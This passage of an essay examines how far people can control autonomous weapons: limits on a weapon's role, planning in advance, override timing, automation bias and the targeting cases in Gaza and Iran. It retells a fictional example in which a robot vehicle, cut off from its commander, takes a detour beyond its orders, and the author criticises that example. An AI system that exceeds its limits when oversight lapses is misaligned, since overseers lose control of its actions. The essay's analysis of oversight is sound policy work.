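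People in a city under bombardment may well prefer that risk to having no defence, and they would often be right. The battery is much safer if the authorities have closed the airspace, warned pilots and grounded civilian drones. But those measures limit the surroundings rather than the machine's role, and without them a purely defensive weapon can still operate over a large area full of civilians.

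### Recommending but not firing

The strictest limit would allow decision-support systems but keep the machine from firing at all. This position follows from Asaro's view that no machine should have the authority to start using lethal force. The limit gives a person the chance to catch the software's mistakes before anyone is hurt.

The American directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group of targets. This includes munitions that lock on only after launch, if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view at that moment. Such a munition may still find something the operator did not select.

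Limiting the machine to recommending targets also gives less protection when it produces them faster than people can check them. IANS cites a Washington Post report that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers may have shared the work, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target.

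CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would bring the most influential part of the process under review, even when a different machine delivers the explosive. The rule could be too broad, since a program that only sorts photographs would not need the same scrutiny as one that writes a target list.

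An army could test which role its software plays by putting known false targets on the list during exercises and counting how many the officers reject. If they reject nearly all of them, the software is only recommending targets, but if they approve most of them, it is choosing the targets in practice.

### How roles widen

A weapon's role may change after it is approved, and each change can look reasonable to the people who make it. An enemy who loses tanks to a munition that recognises only tanks will start using pickup trucks. The army using the munition then has a strong reason to add pickups to its target profile, which it can do with a software update. Soldiers may also move a defensive gun from a desert base to one beside a city, or leave it in automatic mode for a week because the attacks keep coming.

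Some limits are harder to loosen because they are part of the hardware. The Harpy detects radar signals, so it would need a different sensor to attack lorries. A munition with a camera can detect lorries and people, and only its software keeps it from attacking them. If two weapons could do the same job, the one whose sensor cannot detect people offers a more dependable limit.

The Department of Defense anticipated this problem. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those in the original approval. Commanders also need specific approval to use a weapon outside the defensive role that made it exempt. The word "substantially" is the weak point, because a profile could grow from tanks to armoured carriers, then to lorries that tow guns, and finally to all lorries, without any single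 step seeming large enough for a new review. Reviewers would have to compare each version with the one officials originally approved, not with the version before it.

Recent American policy has favoured speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum on defences against drones that the defence secretary signed on 28 September 2026. Military services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and they must draw on clearances already given elsewhere in the department. The memorandum covers many kinds of equipment, not only autonomous weapons, and does not change the rules on operational use. This approach makes sense for a base under attack, where waiting months for paperwork can also get people killed. But a system moved from a desert to a city might not get a new safety review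 unless officials regard the move as a material change.

Limiting the machine's role also requires someone to notice when that role changes. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. But without monitoring, an army may not learn that its anti-tank weapon has begun attacking lorries until after the attacks.

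## Is it enough to decide in advance, when the operation is planned?

Limits on a machine's role don't settle where or when it may operate, or what else will be there. Some writers think people can settle all of this beforehand and need not be involved when the weapon fires. They want people to use their judgement during preparation, when they choose the zone, find out who lives in it, test the weapon and set a time limit. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, an American defence institute in Hawaii, describes a legal duty for commanders to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects. This fits the writers' view, because people can do that before a mission starts.

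### A target the pilot never sees

The best argument for this view comes from how air forces already work. Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons*, drew on conversations with more than 50 practitioners and on military exercises she attended. (The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned her research, according to the ICRC.) She describes an F-16 pilot who has to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs, on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off the pilot receives a package that contains:

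- a description of the target
- its coordinates
- an estimate of the harm to civilians, which is low if the crew follows the planned precautions
- the recommended number and type of weapons
- the exact point of impact
- the weather forecast

The pilot then flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. Cloud hides the target, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and on the intelligence staff, lawyers and commander who approved the target earlier. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask permission again. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself. Ekelhof points out that the pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law during the flight.

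She concludes that control is "distributed" among many people, most of whom do their part before the aircraft leaves the ground. We should therefore ask whether the whole organisation, rather than the pilot, controls the important decisions. Just Security, an American law and policy site, has published a similar argument that a pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range still has meaningful control, despite relying entirely on sensors.

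Ekelhof is right that the person who fires need not be the person who judges. But in her example, somebody had studied that particular compound, which does not move, and estimated the harm around it. When a munition searches a valley for any tank, nobody has studied the tank it will hit. She also describes "dynamic" missions, in which a pilot may start with only an area and a time, receive targets during the flight, and may not know what type of target each one is. These missions are closer to a search by machine, but a person still picks out each target.

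### Control through design

Ekelhof's account concerns how an army uses a weapon. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, argues that people also need control at a second level, the weapon's design. He borrows two conditions from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The first, "tracking", requires the weapon's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people. For example, if a commander wants to spare farm vehicles, the weapon must behave differently when it encounters one. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them morally responsible for its effects.

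A stop button alone does not satisfy these conditions, because a commander may be able to switch a weapon off without understanding why it acts as it does. But its designers might understand it, and Umbrello would then say that the designers have control.

Umbrello applies this to a weapon that kills civilians. If the deaths fall within the harm that planners accepted, investigators can trace them to the briefing. If the weapon kills far more people than the plan allowed, investigators have to ask whether its designers made it respond to the commanders' intentions. If they didn't, the weapon was not under meaningful control and its deployment was unlawful. Umbrello concludes that full autonomy is not a problem when both levels of control are strict enough, though he does not recommend building such weapons.

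Deciding in advance helps to assign responsibility after an attack, but it protects civilians only if the planners foresaw the situation. Umbrello admits that planning may not be enough for ground systems, which encounter changing situations even inside their approved zone. He thinks aircraft are an easier case, but his example is Ekelhof's raid on a fixed compound. A loitering munition is also an aircraft, and the traffic below it changes constantly. Whether the scene can change between planning and strike therefore matters more than whether the weapon is on the ground or in the air.

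### Command instead of control

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complained that nobody knew what "meaningful human control" meant. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing the phrase. They take control to mean supervision by a person who can observe the machine and intervene. They argue that such supervision wastes the benefits of autonomy, slows decisions and gives the enemy a communications link to attack.

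Hepworth and colleagues want machines to receive orders through "mission command", a practice that many Western armies have adopted and that goes back to nineteenth-century Prussia. A commander explains the mission's purpose, general method and desired result, which together are called the commander's intent. The commander also sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and subordinates work out the details. In a 2023 paper, S. K. Devitt compared instructions to a weapon with the directives that patients write in advance about their medical care.

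Their own example is fictional and involves no attack. A robot vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and the commander chooses a partly hidden one. Its orders are to put concealment before speed and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander later learns of this and approves.

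Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. But if a weapon relaxed its limits whenever the enemy jammed its communications link, the limits would fail when nobody could correct it. A commander who can approve a detour afterwards cannot undo a strike outside the permitted zone. A weapon would therefore need some limits that it may never reinterpret, such as the boundary, the expiry time and the types of target, even if it were free to choose its route.

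Mission command also relies on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that this cannot exist with a machine. They replace it with the commander's confidence in a system that experts have tested and certified. That confidence is justified only if the tests resemble the mission, so good planning is still necessary.

### What the staff have to prepare

For a munition that searches an area, the preparation consists of roughly seven tasks. The staff begin by surveying the area for civilians and for protected sites such as hospitals and schools. *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US military academy, objects that the law of war already requires commanders to gather such information, so calling this human control adds nothing. The duty is old, but a search makes it much larger, because the staff have to study every place where the munition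 might find a match, rather than just a compound they plan to bomb and its surroundings.

They then draw the zone and mark no-fire areas inside it, which have to extend beyond the walls of each site. If the munition may misjudge its position by 300 metres and its fragments are dangerous at 200 metres, it needs to stay at least 500 metres away from a school. A circle of that radius covers about 0.8 square kilometres, so twenty of them would cover almost 16 square kilometres.

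When the staff choose target profiles, they need to find out what else in the zone would match them. Responsible Statecraft, an American online magazine, warns that targeting systems learn from earlier operations, including the mistakes and assumptions made in them. A profile that worked in one war may match the wrong vehicles in the next.

Tests under local conditions can reveal such problems. Testers should use the vehicles, crops, dust and weather that the munition will encounter. But just before an operation, they seldom have time for the thousands of trials needed to show that mistakes are rare. If the munition ignores all 60 local tractors in a test, that rules out little more than a gross failure.

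The expiry time should depend on how quickly the survey goes out of date. Suppose something important changes in the zone at random, once every 50 hours on average. The chance that nothing has changed after t hours is exp(−t/50), which is 89 per cent after six hours but only 3 per cent after a week. A commander who wants to be 90 per cent sure that the survey still holds would have to end the mission after about five hours.

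The staff also have to brief everyone whose work affects the mission, including neighbouring units and aircrews. Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for the Geneva talks, says that users must understand the intended outcome, the technology and the context in which it will operate. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" was not thinking of the batteries' automatic mode. A briefing should prevent that kind of mistake, though people sometimes forget what they were told.

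Finally, the staff write down the events that would cancel the mission, such as a ceasefire, a column of refugees or the loss of satellite navigation. The munition can shut itself down if it loses navigation, but it cannot detect a ceasefire, so someone has to watch for one and be able to stop a mission already under way.

### Kill boxes

Armed forces already authorize attacks across whole areas in advance. A kill box is a three-dimensional block of space, usually drawn on a map grid, in which aircraft may attack ground targets without further coordination with commanders on the ground. The US Air Force developed the idea in the late 1980s and used it against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. A "blue" kill box permits these air attacks, and a "purple" one also permits fire from artillery and other surface weapons. Friendly troops stay out of the box unless a no-fire area covers them.

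The box saves time and helps units avoid hitting one another, but pilots still have to identify each target, consider the likely harm to civilians and follow the rules of engagement.

If an autonomous weapon replaces the pilot in a kill box, nobody makes the pilot's checks during the attack. The weapon applies only the checks that people have built into it, such as a target profile, a boundary and perhaps a rule to break off if it detects a person. A pilot who sees a funeral procession beside a tank can hold fire even if the orders don't mention funerals. The difference is smaller at night or from high altitude, when the pilot may not see the procession either. Still, an army that reused its kill boxes for autonomous weapons without changing them would have made sure that its own troops were out of the area, but not that civilians were.

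### Six hours at sea

Two invented missions show that whether it is enough to decide in advance depends heavily on the place and the time. In the first, a navy expects enemy missile boats to cross a square of sea 20 kilometres on each side. It plans to send munitions to search the square from ten in the evening until four in the morning. It has announced that the area is closed, and a patrol aircraft surveys it just before the launch.

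The survey has to extend far beyond the square. A fishing boat that travels at 10 knots covers 111 kilometres in six hours, so any boat within that distance could enter the zone before the mission ends. To find them all, the aircraft would have to search about 48,000 square kilometres. For a two-hour mission, it would need to look only 37 kilometres beyond the edge and search about 7,700 square kilometres, roughly one-sixth of the area.

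Suppose that, despite the warning, an average of one civilian vessel strays into the zone every two nights, and that the munitions attack 2 per cent of such vessels. The expected number of wrong attacks is then 0.01 per night, or one every hundred nights.

The plan is most likely to fail after a munition first hits a missile boat. Survivors may end up in the water, and other vessels may come to rescue them. The survey did not include those vessels, because they came in response to the attack. The staff can foresee this, however, and prohibit further attacks within several kilometres of the first hit. They should also cancel the mission if the waves grow higher than any in the tests.

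### A week over farmland

In the second mission, an army wants to search 400 square kilometres of farmland for enemy armoured vehicles. It plans to launch munitions in relays from Monday to Sunday. Combine harvesters and large tractors have hot engines and are about as big as some armoured vehicles. The staff survey the district on a rainy weekend and expect the munitions to encounter ten such machines a day, or 70 over the week. If the munitions attack 2 per cent of them, they will make 1.4 wrong attacks on average. That is already hard to justify, but the commander approves the plan.

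| Day | What changes | What goes wrong with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Nothing important | The survey still holds |
| Tuesday | Families return to two empty villages | The civilian survey is out of date |
| Wednesday | Doctors move a clinic into a barn | No no-fire area covers the barn |
| Thursday | The rain stops and the harvest begins | Encounters rise to 60 a day, in dust that the tests did not include |
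| Friday | The enemy parks armoured vehicles beside harvesters | Even a correct attack may kill farm workers |
| Saturday | Friendly troops enter the district | Their vehicles match the target profile too |
| Sunday | Both sides agree a truce to collect the wounded | The munitions have no way to detect it |

The harvest alone raises the week's encounters from 70 to 270 (three days with ten encounters each and four with 60) and the expected wrong attacks from 1.4 to 5.4. This assumes the munitions perform no worse in the dust than in the tests. The staff could have predicted the harvest, but they could not have known a week ahead which day the rain would stop.

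Friday's change is different because the enemy made it in response to the plan. After several days of losses, an enemy can work out what the munitions avoid. If the munitions never attack within 500 metres of a school, a commander willing to break the law will park there. If one relay replaces another at noon every day, convoys will move at noon. An enemy has much less time to learn such patterns during a six-hour mission at sea.

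Hepworth and colleagues say that one of the main differences between military robots and others is that military robots face an enemy who is trying to defeat them. For this reason, they argue for giving machines more freedom to act when communications fail. More freedom might also make a weapon harder to trick, but planners could foresee less of what it would do. The case for deciding in advance depends on that foresight, so planners cannot solve the problem simply by making the rules more flexible.

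### Who runs the campaign?

Heather Roff's objection would apply even if nothing in the district changed. She described it in 2014 as the Strategic Robot Problem. Armed forces create target lists through a process that starts from their military objectives. Roff argues that this work is inherently strategic, and that handing it to a machine undermines the existing command structure and makes the human commander redundant.

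Suppose the farmland contains thirty enemy armoured vehicles, all lawful targets. The commander may want to leave the northern ones alone for now, because attacking them would reveal where the next offensive will begin. Another group may belong to a unit whose officers are secretly negotiating a surrender. The munitions attack whichever vehicles they find first, so the search pattern determines the order of attacks. Roff's objection is much weaker at sea, where the commander wants to stop every missile boat that night and it hardly matters which one the munitions hit first.

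The objection is stronger against the system that Hepworth and colleagues propose, in which a machine could divide a mission into parts and assign them to other machines. In a related warning about an "AI commander", the European Leadership Network, a think tank, argues that if armed forces automate the whole decision cycle, AI will become a strategic actor in practice, even if nobody intended that.

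In their joint paper, Roff and Moyes insist on human control at the tactical level, over each attack. They argue that orders from a higher headquarters are not enough, and that a weapon must not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. They acknowledge that the law leaves some doubt about how many strikes make up one attack.

This rule is hard to reconcile with Ekelhof's F-16 example. The people who judged whether the attack was lawful worked at the operational level, above the tactical one, and the pilot judged very little. But those people had studied the particular compound, and that seems to matter more than the level at which they worked. The rule is more convincing if it requires a person to judge each target in its surroundings while the information is still relevant. A week-long plan for a farming district cannot meet that requirement.

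### Smaller and shorter missions

Defenders of advance planning can accept much of this criticism and plan for more limited operations. Boulanin and colleagues describe the basic worry as a growing distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences. Smaller zones and shorter missions directly reduce the distance in space and time, and fresh surveys help with understanding.

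Over the farmland, the army could replace the week-long mission with 28 missions of six hours each. It could divide the district into sixteen squares of 25 square kilometres and allow attacks only in those where it expects enemy vehicles. Each permission would lapse unless an officer renewed it after a new survey.

Suppose the harvest begins on Thursday, just after an officer has renewed permission for the whole district. In the next six hours, the munitions encounter 15 machines and make an average of 0.3 wrong attacks. The next survey then shows the harvest, and the officer suspends the mission. Adding the 0.6 wrong attacks expected from Monday to Wednesday brings the total to 0.9, instead of 5.4. The drawback is that any enemy vehicles in the district escape the munitions for the rest of the week.

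The extra staff work is manageable. If each permission for one square takes three hours of work and four squares are open at a time, the work takes 336 hours a week, or two people on duty around the clock. Opening all sixteen squares would take eight people. Surveillance may be the greater burden, because someone has to examine the ground again every six hours. An army with the drones to do this might be able to use them to find targets for people to approve, and would then need an autonomous weapon less.

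Renewal can also become a habit. After twenty missions without a complaint, an officer may sign the next permission without studying the survey. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) propose making the stricter levels of human control the default, because people cannot be certain how these weapons will behave. Under such a rule, the navy would have to justify an exception for its closed patch of sea, and the army would find it much harder to justify one for its farmland.

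The faster the surroundings change, the shorter a mission should be. If an officer looks at a vehicle in a field and then gives permission for ten minutes over that field alone, this differs little in practice from approving the attack itself. Longer missions save more work but leave more to chance. Renewal also requires a working link, so an enemy who jams it can end the mission. The army would temporarily lose the use of its munitions, but unlike the robot ambulance, the munitions would not exceed their orders when nobody answered.

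## Can a person override the machine in time?

Plans can go out of date during a mission, so most proposals also require a person to watch the weapon and be able to stop it. This protects people only if the supervisor reacts in time.

### What an override needs

An override needs a working link between the weapon and its supervisor, and a display that shows when something is wrong. The supervisor needs enough time to notice the error and respond, and the authority to stop the attack without asking anyone else. The weapon must also still be able to stop.

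Suppose a munition takes 15 seconds to dive on a target and cannot pull out in the last 3. Its supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice an alert and 30 to check the picture, and the order to stop takes 2 seconds to arrive. Stopping the attack therefore takes 37 seconds, but the dive allows only 12. The munition would have to alert the supervisor to its target at least 25 seconds before it started to dive.

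| Requirement | Problem in a larger area | Problem with more weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A working link | Distance, hills and jammers interrupt it | Weapons compete for the same radio channels |
| A display that shows the error | The supervisor knows less about each place | One wrong symbol is harder to spot among hundreds |
| Enough time | Relays delay pictures and orders | Several attacks need checking at once |
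| Authority to act | The area may cross boundaries between commands | The weapons may belong to several units |
| A weapon that can still stop | Some weapons are out of contact | More are in the last seconds of a dive |

If each of the five requirements were met 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be met only 77 per cent of the time. In war, the requirements also tend to fail together, because an enemy who attacks in large numbers is likely to jam the radios too.

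Poor software can make a display hard to use even when the link works. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that the way armed forces buy and develop software contributed to several accidents, including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. He also describes the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, which killed ten sailors. The navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. A navy review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators who had trained on older systems.

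### How many weapons one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can operate at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from how long a machine can be left alone and how long each check takes:

fan-out = (time left alone + time per check) / time per check

If a machine can work alone for 270 seconds and each check takes 30 seconds, one supervisor can oversee (270 + 30) / 30 = 10 machines, returning to each one every five minutes. If each check takes a minute, the number drops to 5.5.

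Olsen and Goodrich warn that each machine takes more effort to manage as more are added, because the supervisor has to remember what all of them are doing. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study by Olsen and Wood in which people directed simulated robots in a search task. Performance levelled off at about eight robots per person, though Olsen and Wood expected the number to depend heavily on the task.

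The formula also assumes that a machine left alone gradually becomes less effective. But a munition may search well for an hour, then pick the wrong vehicle and hit it within 15 seconds. A supervisor who checks it every five minutes will probably miss the error unless the munition sends an alert before it attacks. For weapons, the number of engagements that need checking therefore matters more than the number of machines in the air.

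For the same reason, we can learn little about overrides from impressive swarm trials. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET to develop swarms for use in cities. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how one team tested its system at five urban training ranges over four years. In one of the last experiments, the team examined whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres. By the later trials, the team reports, it could consistently field large swarms by giving them mission-level objectives. But an order to surround a building is one decision, however many vehicles carry it out, and if those vehicles then selected 60 targets, someone would have to check each one.

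Suppose they did so within ten minutes and each check took 30 seconds. The checks would add up to 30 minutes of work, so they would need three supervisors with no other task. Three would be enough only if the attacks were evenly spaced. If attacks arrive at random, queues form well before a supervisor is fully occupied. A supervisor who receives an average of one target a minute is busy half the time, and the average wait before a check begins is about 15 seconds. If targets arrive every 33 seconds on average, the supervisor is busy 90 per cent of the time and the average wait rises to 135 seconds. A munition that dives after 25 seconds will usually have hit something before the check begins.

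An army can add supervisors, but a larger area requires more of them and a reliable way to decide who watches which weapon. Over a large area, an override is therefore better at ending an operation that is going wrong than at saving a particular lorry. One person who notices a pattern of errors can order every weapon to stop, even if nobody had time to check the first few attacks.

### Whether supervisors notice the mistake

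People also have to be willing to disagree with the machine. Two related experiments have measured automation bias in military scenarios.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own side's or an enemy's from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most of these rounds, after they answered, they received advice that might be right or wrong. They were told that the advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and that this adviser either had been thoroughly tested or was still in testing. They could then change their answer.

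Participants were more likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested. The study also found that people with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to automation bias than those with a lot, though the bias did not simply fall as knowledge increased. The researchers compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the first survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the civilians.

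Those percentages understate the problem because they include many trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. If software sent 100 wrong targets to cadets like these, they might accept about eight, assuming they could check the targets as easily as the aircraft in the experiment.

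The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust of the software, because the number of trials suggests that the figure includes cases where participants had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

The cadets' better results are encouraging, but military training may not have caused them. The cadets were already much better at the task during practice, getting 77 per cent correct against the civilians' 52 per cent. They were also all at one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and had taken the survey three years earlier.

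The experiment's more serious limitation as evidence about overrides is that it asked people to respond to advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure failures to act when a system gives no prompt, which is the mistake a supervisor with an override is most likely to make. Participants also identified the aircraft themselves before they saw the advice, whereas a weapons supervisor usually sees the machine's answer first.

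More accurate software may even make supervisors less alert. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a weapon picks the right target 499 times out of 500, its supervisor gets used to not intervening.

The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Hawley criticised the uncritical trust in Patriot's automation and training that relied on routine drills. Such drills teach a crew what to do when the system works as expected, but a supervisor is most needed when it doesn't, and must understand the machine well enough to recognise when that happens. Automation can therefore reduce the number of people an army needs while increasing the skill each of them must have.

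### Was approval more than formal in Gaza?

Human approval is safer than an override only if someone really checks each target. The best-known allegations of hurried approval concern Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. Intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. The list of potential targets reached as many as 37,000 people, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of the allegations. The officers said they knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate, yet spent seconds on each target, mostly to confirm the target was a man. One source put it at 20 seconds and described himself as a "rubber stamp", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

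The Israeli army disputes this account and says analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the army also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the army describes the software as a tool for managing intelligence that finds correlations in data.

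Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds was probably wrong, citing later reporting by The Washington Post. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders would accept. That would shift responsibility from hurried analysts to the people who set the rules, but anyone wrongly targeted would be no safer.

The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. The army has an interest in denying those accounts, and a rule that requires independent checks does not show how often analysts carried them out. The evidence also does not show how long a typical review took.

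If the officers' account is accurate, though, the approval was little more than a formality, and the problem was as much what they checked as how long they took. The West Point cadets could check an aircraft in 10 seconds because the picture showed the features that mattered, but nobody can tell from a picture whether a man belongs to an armed group. If a tenth of the people on a list of 37,000 were not militants, 3,700 people would be on it by mistake, and checking that each target was a man would rule out only the women and girls among them.

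Longer reviews were possible. The 37,000 checks would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Fifty analysts working 12 hours a day could finish the half-hour checks in about a month, though an army under pressure to strike quickly may choose not to wait that long. RUSI suggests that pressure to produce targets, tired analysts and automation bias probably contributed to hurried reviews.

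### What is known about Iran

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 was even faster. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps had earlier used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps used 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. The smaller staff leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

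Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in a March video quoted by DefenseScoop that humans would always make the final decision on "what to shoot and what not to shoot". He also said that with AI, work that used to take hours or days could take seconds. No reliable public figure exists for how long officers spent reviewing each target.

The attack on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is better evidence of what people can miss when they approve a strike. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, most of them children. The school was on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite pictures showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, but the targeting database still classified the site as military.

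Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry described what went wrong in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Before the attack, staff used Maven to do much of the work on target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some expected it to flag outdated intelligence. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from such a team reviewed the site.

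Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon declined to comment while the incident was under investigation. It had still not released its findings by late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials blamed the people who had failed to update the target list. They said human reviewers would normally have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But reviewers with only the old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Comparing recent and older satellite pictures, or searching the internet, could have revealed the school.

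Minab is strong evidence that several layers of human approval can fail together, though only weak evidence that a machine chose the wrong target by itself. Analysts, lawyers and commanders may all approve a target, but if they rely on the same outdated record, they provide much less protection than the same number of independent checks would. In the Minab case, another hour with that record would not have helped the reviewers much.

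Software could provide some of the missing independence. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to reject a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already found anomalies. An American general said AI had cut the time to send intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. A supervisor could use warnings that fast to stop an attack.

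But checks done by software also need to be checked. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, which would leave many errors for people to catch. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. Without such checks, an army cannot know whether its reviewers are catching mistakes.

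### Weapons that stop by themselves

An army can rely less on an alert supervisor if the weapon stops by itself when conditions are no longer right. The most direct way is to make it hold fire when it loses its communications link. The weapon might receive a permission signal every ten seconds and pause after missing three in a row. If ordinary interference blocked 5 per cent of signals at random, about 4 per cent of hour-long missions would include a needless pause. After a real loss of contact, the weapon could still attack for up to 30 seconds, and no one could stop it.

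The military objection is that an enemy could then disarm the weapon with a jammer. One compromise would let a weapon finish an attack its supervisor has already seen, but not start another. The army would also have to protect the signals against forgery, since an enemy who could fake permission might keep a weapon firing after its supervisor ordered it to stop.

A paused munition cannot circle forever, so it needs instructions to return, land or crash somewhere safe, and a timer that disables the warhead if it does none of these. If two independent mechanisms each fail once in 100 missions, both will fail on the same mission once in 10,000, but if they share a battery, one fault can disable both. Self-deactivation prevents a lost weapon from remaining dangerous for days, but it does not protect a bus that the weapon encounters in its first two minutes.

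Limiting the firing rate gives a supervisor more time to intervene during the mission. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot can be left alone for longer, but they consider this a poor tradeoff if the aim is to reach a destination quickly. It may be worthwhile for weapons. If a fleet may attack only once a minute, a supervisor who takes 30 seconds to check a target has time to check most of them. If a software fault makes every attack wrong and the supervisor takes three minutes to notice, the fleet makes about three wrong attacks instead of dozens. The limit has to apply to the whole fleet, because 50 munitions that may each attack once a minute can together make 50 attacks a minute.

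The drawback is that the system would take half an hour to attack thirty tanks crossing a river. A commander could raise the limit for a closed battlefield where the only vehicles are military, but would have to accept that the supervisor could no longer check each attack.

Training can make supervisors more willing to intervene. Airports keep baggage screeners alert by inserting fake images of weapons among the real scans, and an army could similarly add false targets to a supervisor's screen during exercises. The supervisor would get regular practice at rejecting targets, and the army would learn how often they fail to. Training does not give supervisors more time, however, so one who needs 30 seconds to intervene still cannot stop a munition that hits its target in 15.

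### When stopping is dangerous

All these safeguards assume that wrongly holding fire is safer than wrongly firing, which may not be true in missile defence. If missiles are arriving at a ship every five seconds, a 30-second pause lets six through, and one may be enough to sink it. A defence that switched off whenever its supervisor stopped responding would leave the ship undefended if an explosion injured the supervisor.

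A better override would let the supervisor exempt one target without stopping fire on the others. If one of eight approaching objects might be an airliner, the crew could mark it as off limits while the guns continued to fire at the other seven. Someone would still have to pick out the airliner in a few seconds. The ship also needs a different default from a munition that searches for targets, because the ship's crew will die if the defence stops. That reason doesn't apply to an uncrewed boat, whose owner can accept losing it more easily than killing the crew of a fishing vessel.

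Stopping an attack can also endanger the army's own forces. Suppose pilots enter defended airspace because munitions are attacking the enemy's radars. If a supervisor halts every munition after one suspicious strike, the radars can switch on again and guide missiles towards the pilots. The supervisor needs to be able to exclude one valley or one type of target from the attack, and planners need to work out beforehand how the pilots would get home if all the munitions stopped.

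Even a single munition needs a safe place to crash if its supervisor calls off the dive. Over open ground it may be able to turn away and crash in a field, but in a town the nearest clear space may be a playground. Staff therefore have to choose safe crash sites before launch, and the munition has to receive the order while it can still reach one.

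## What are the wider risks, from unintended war to misuse?

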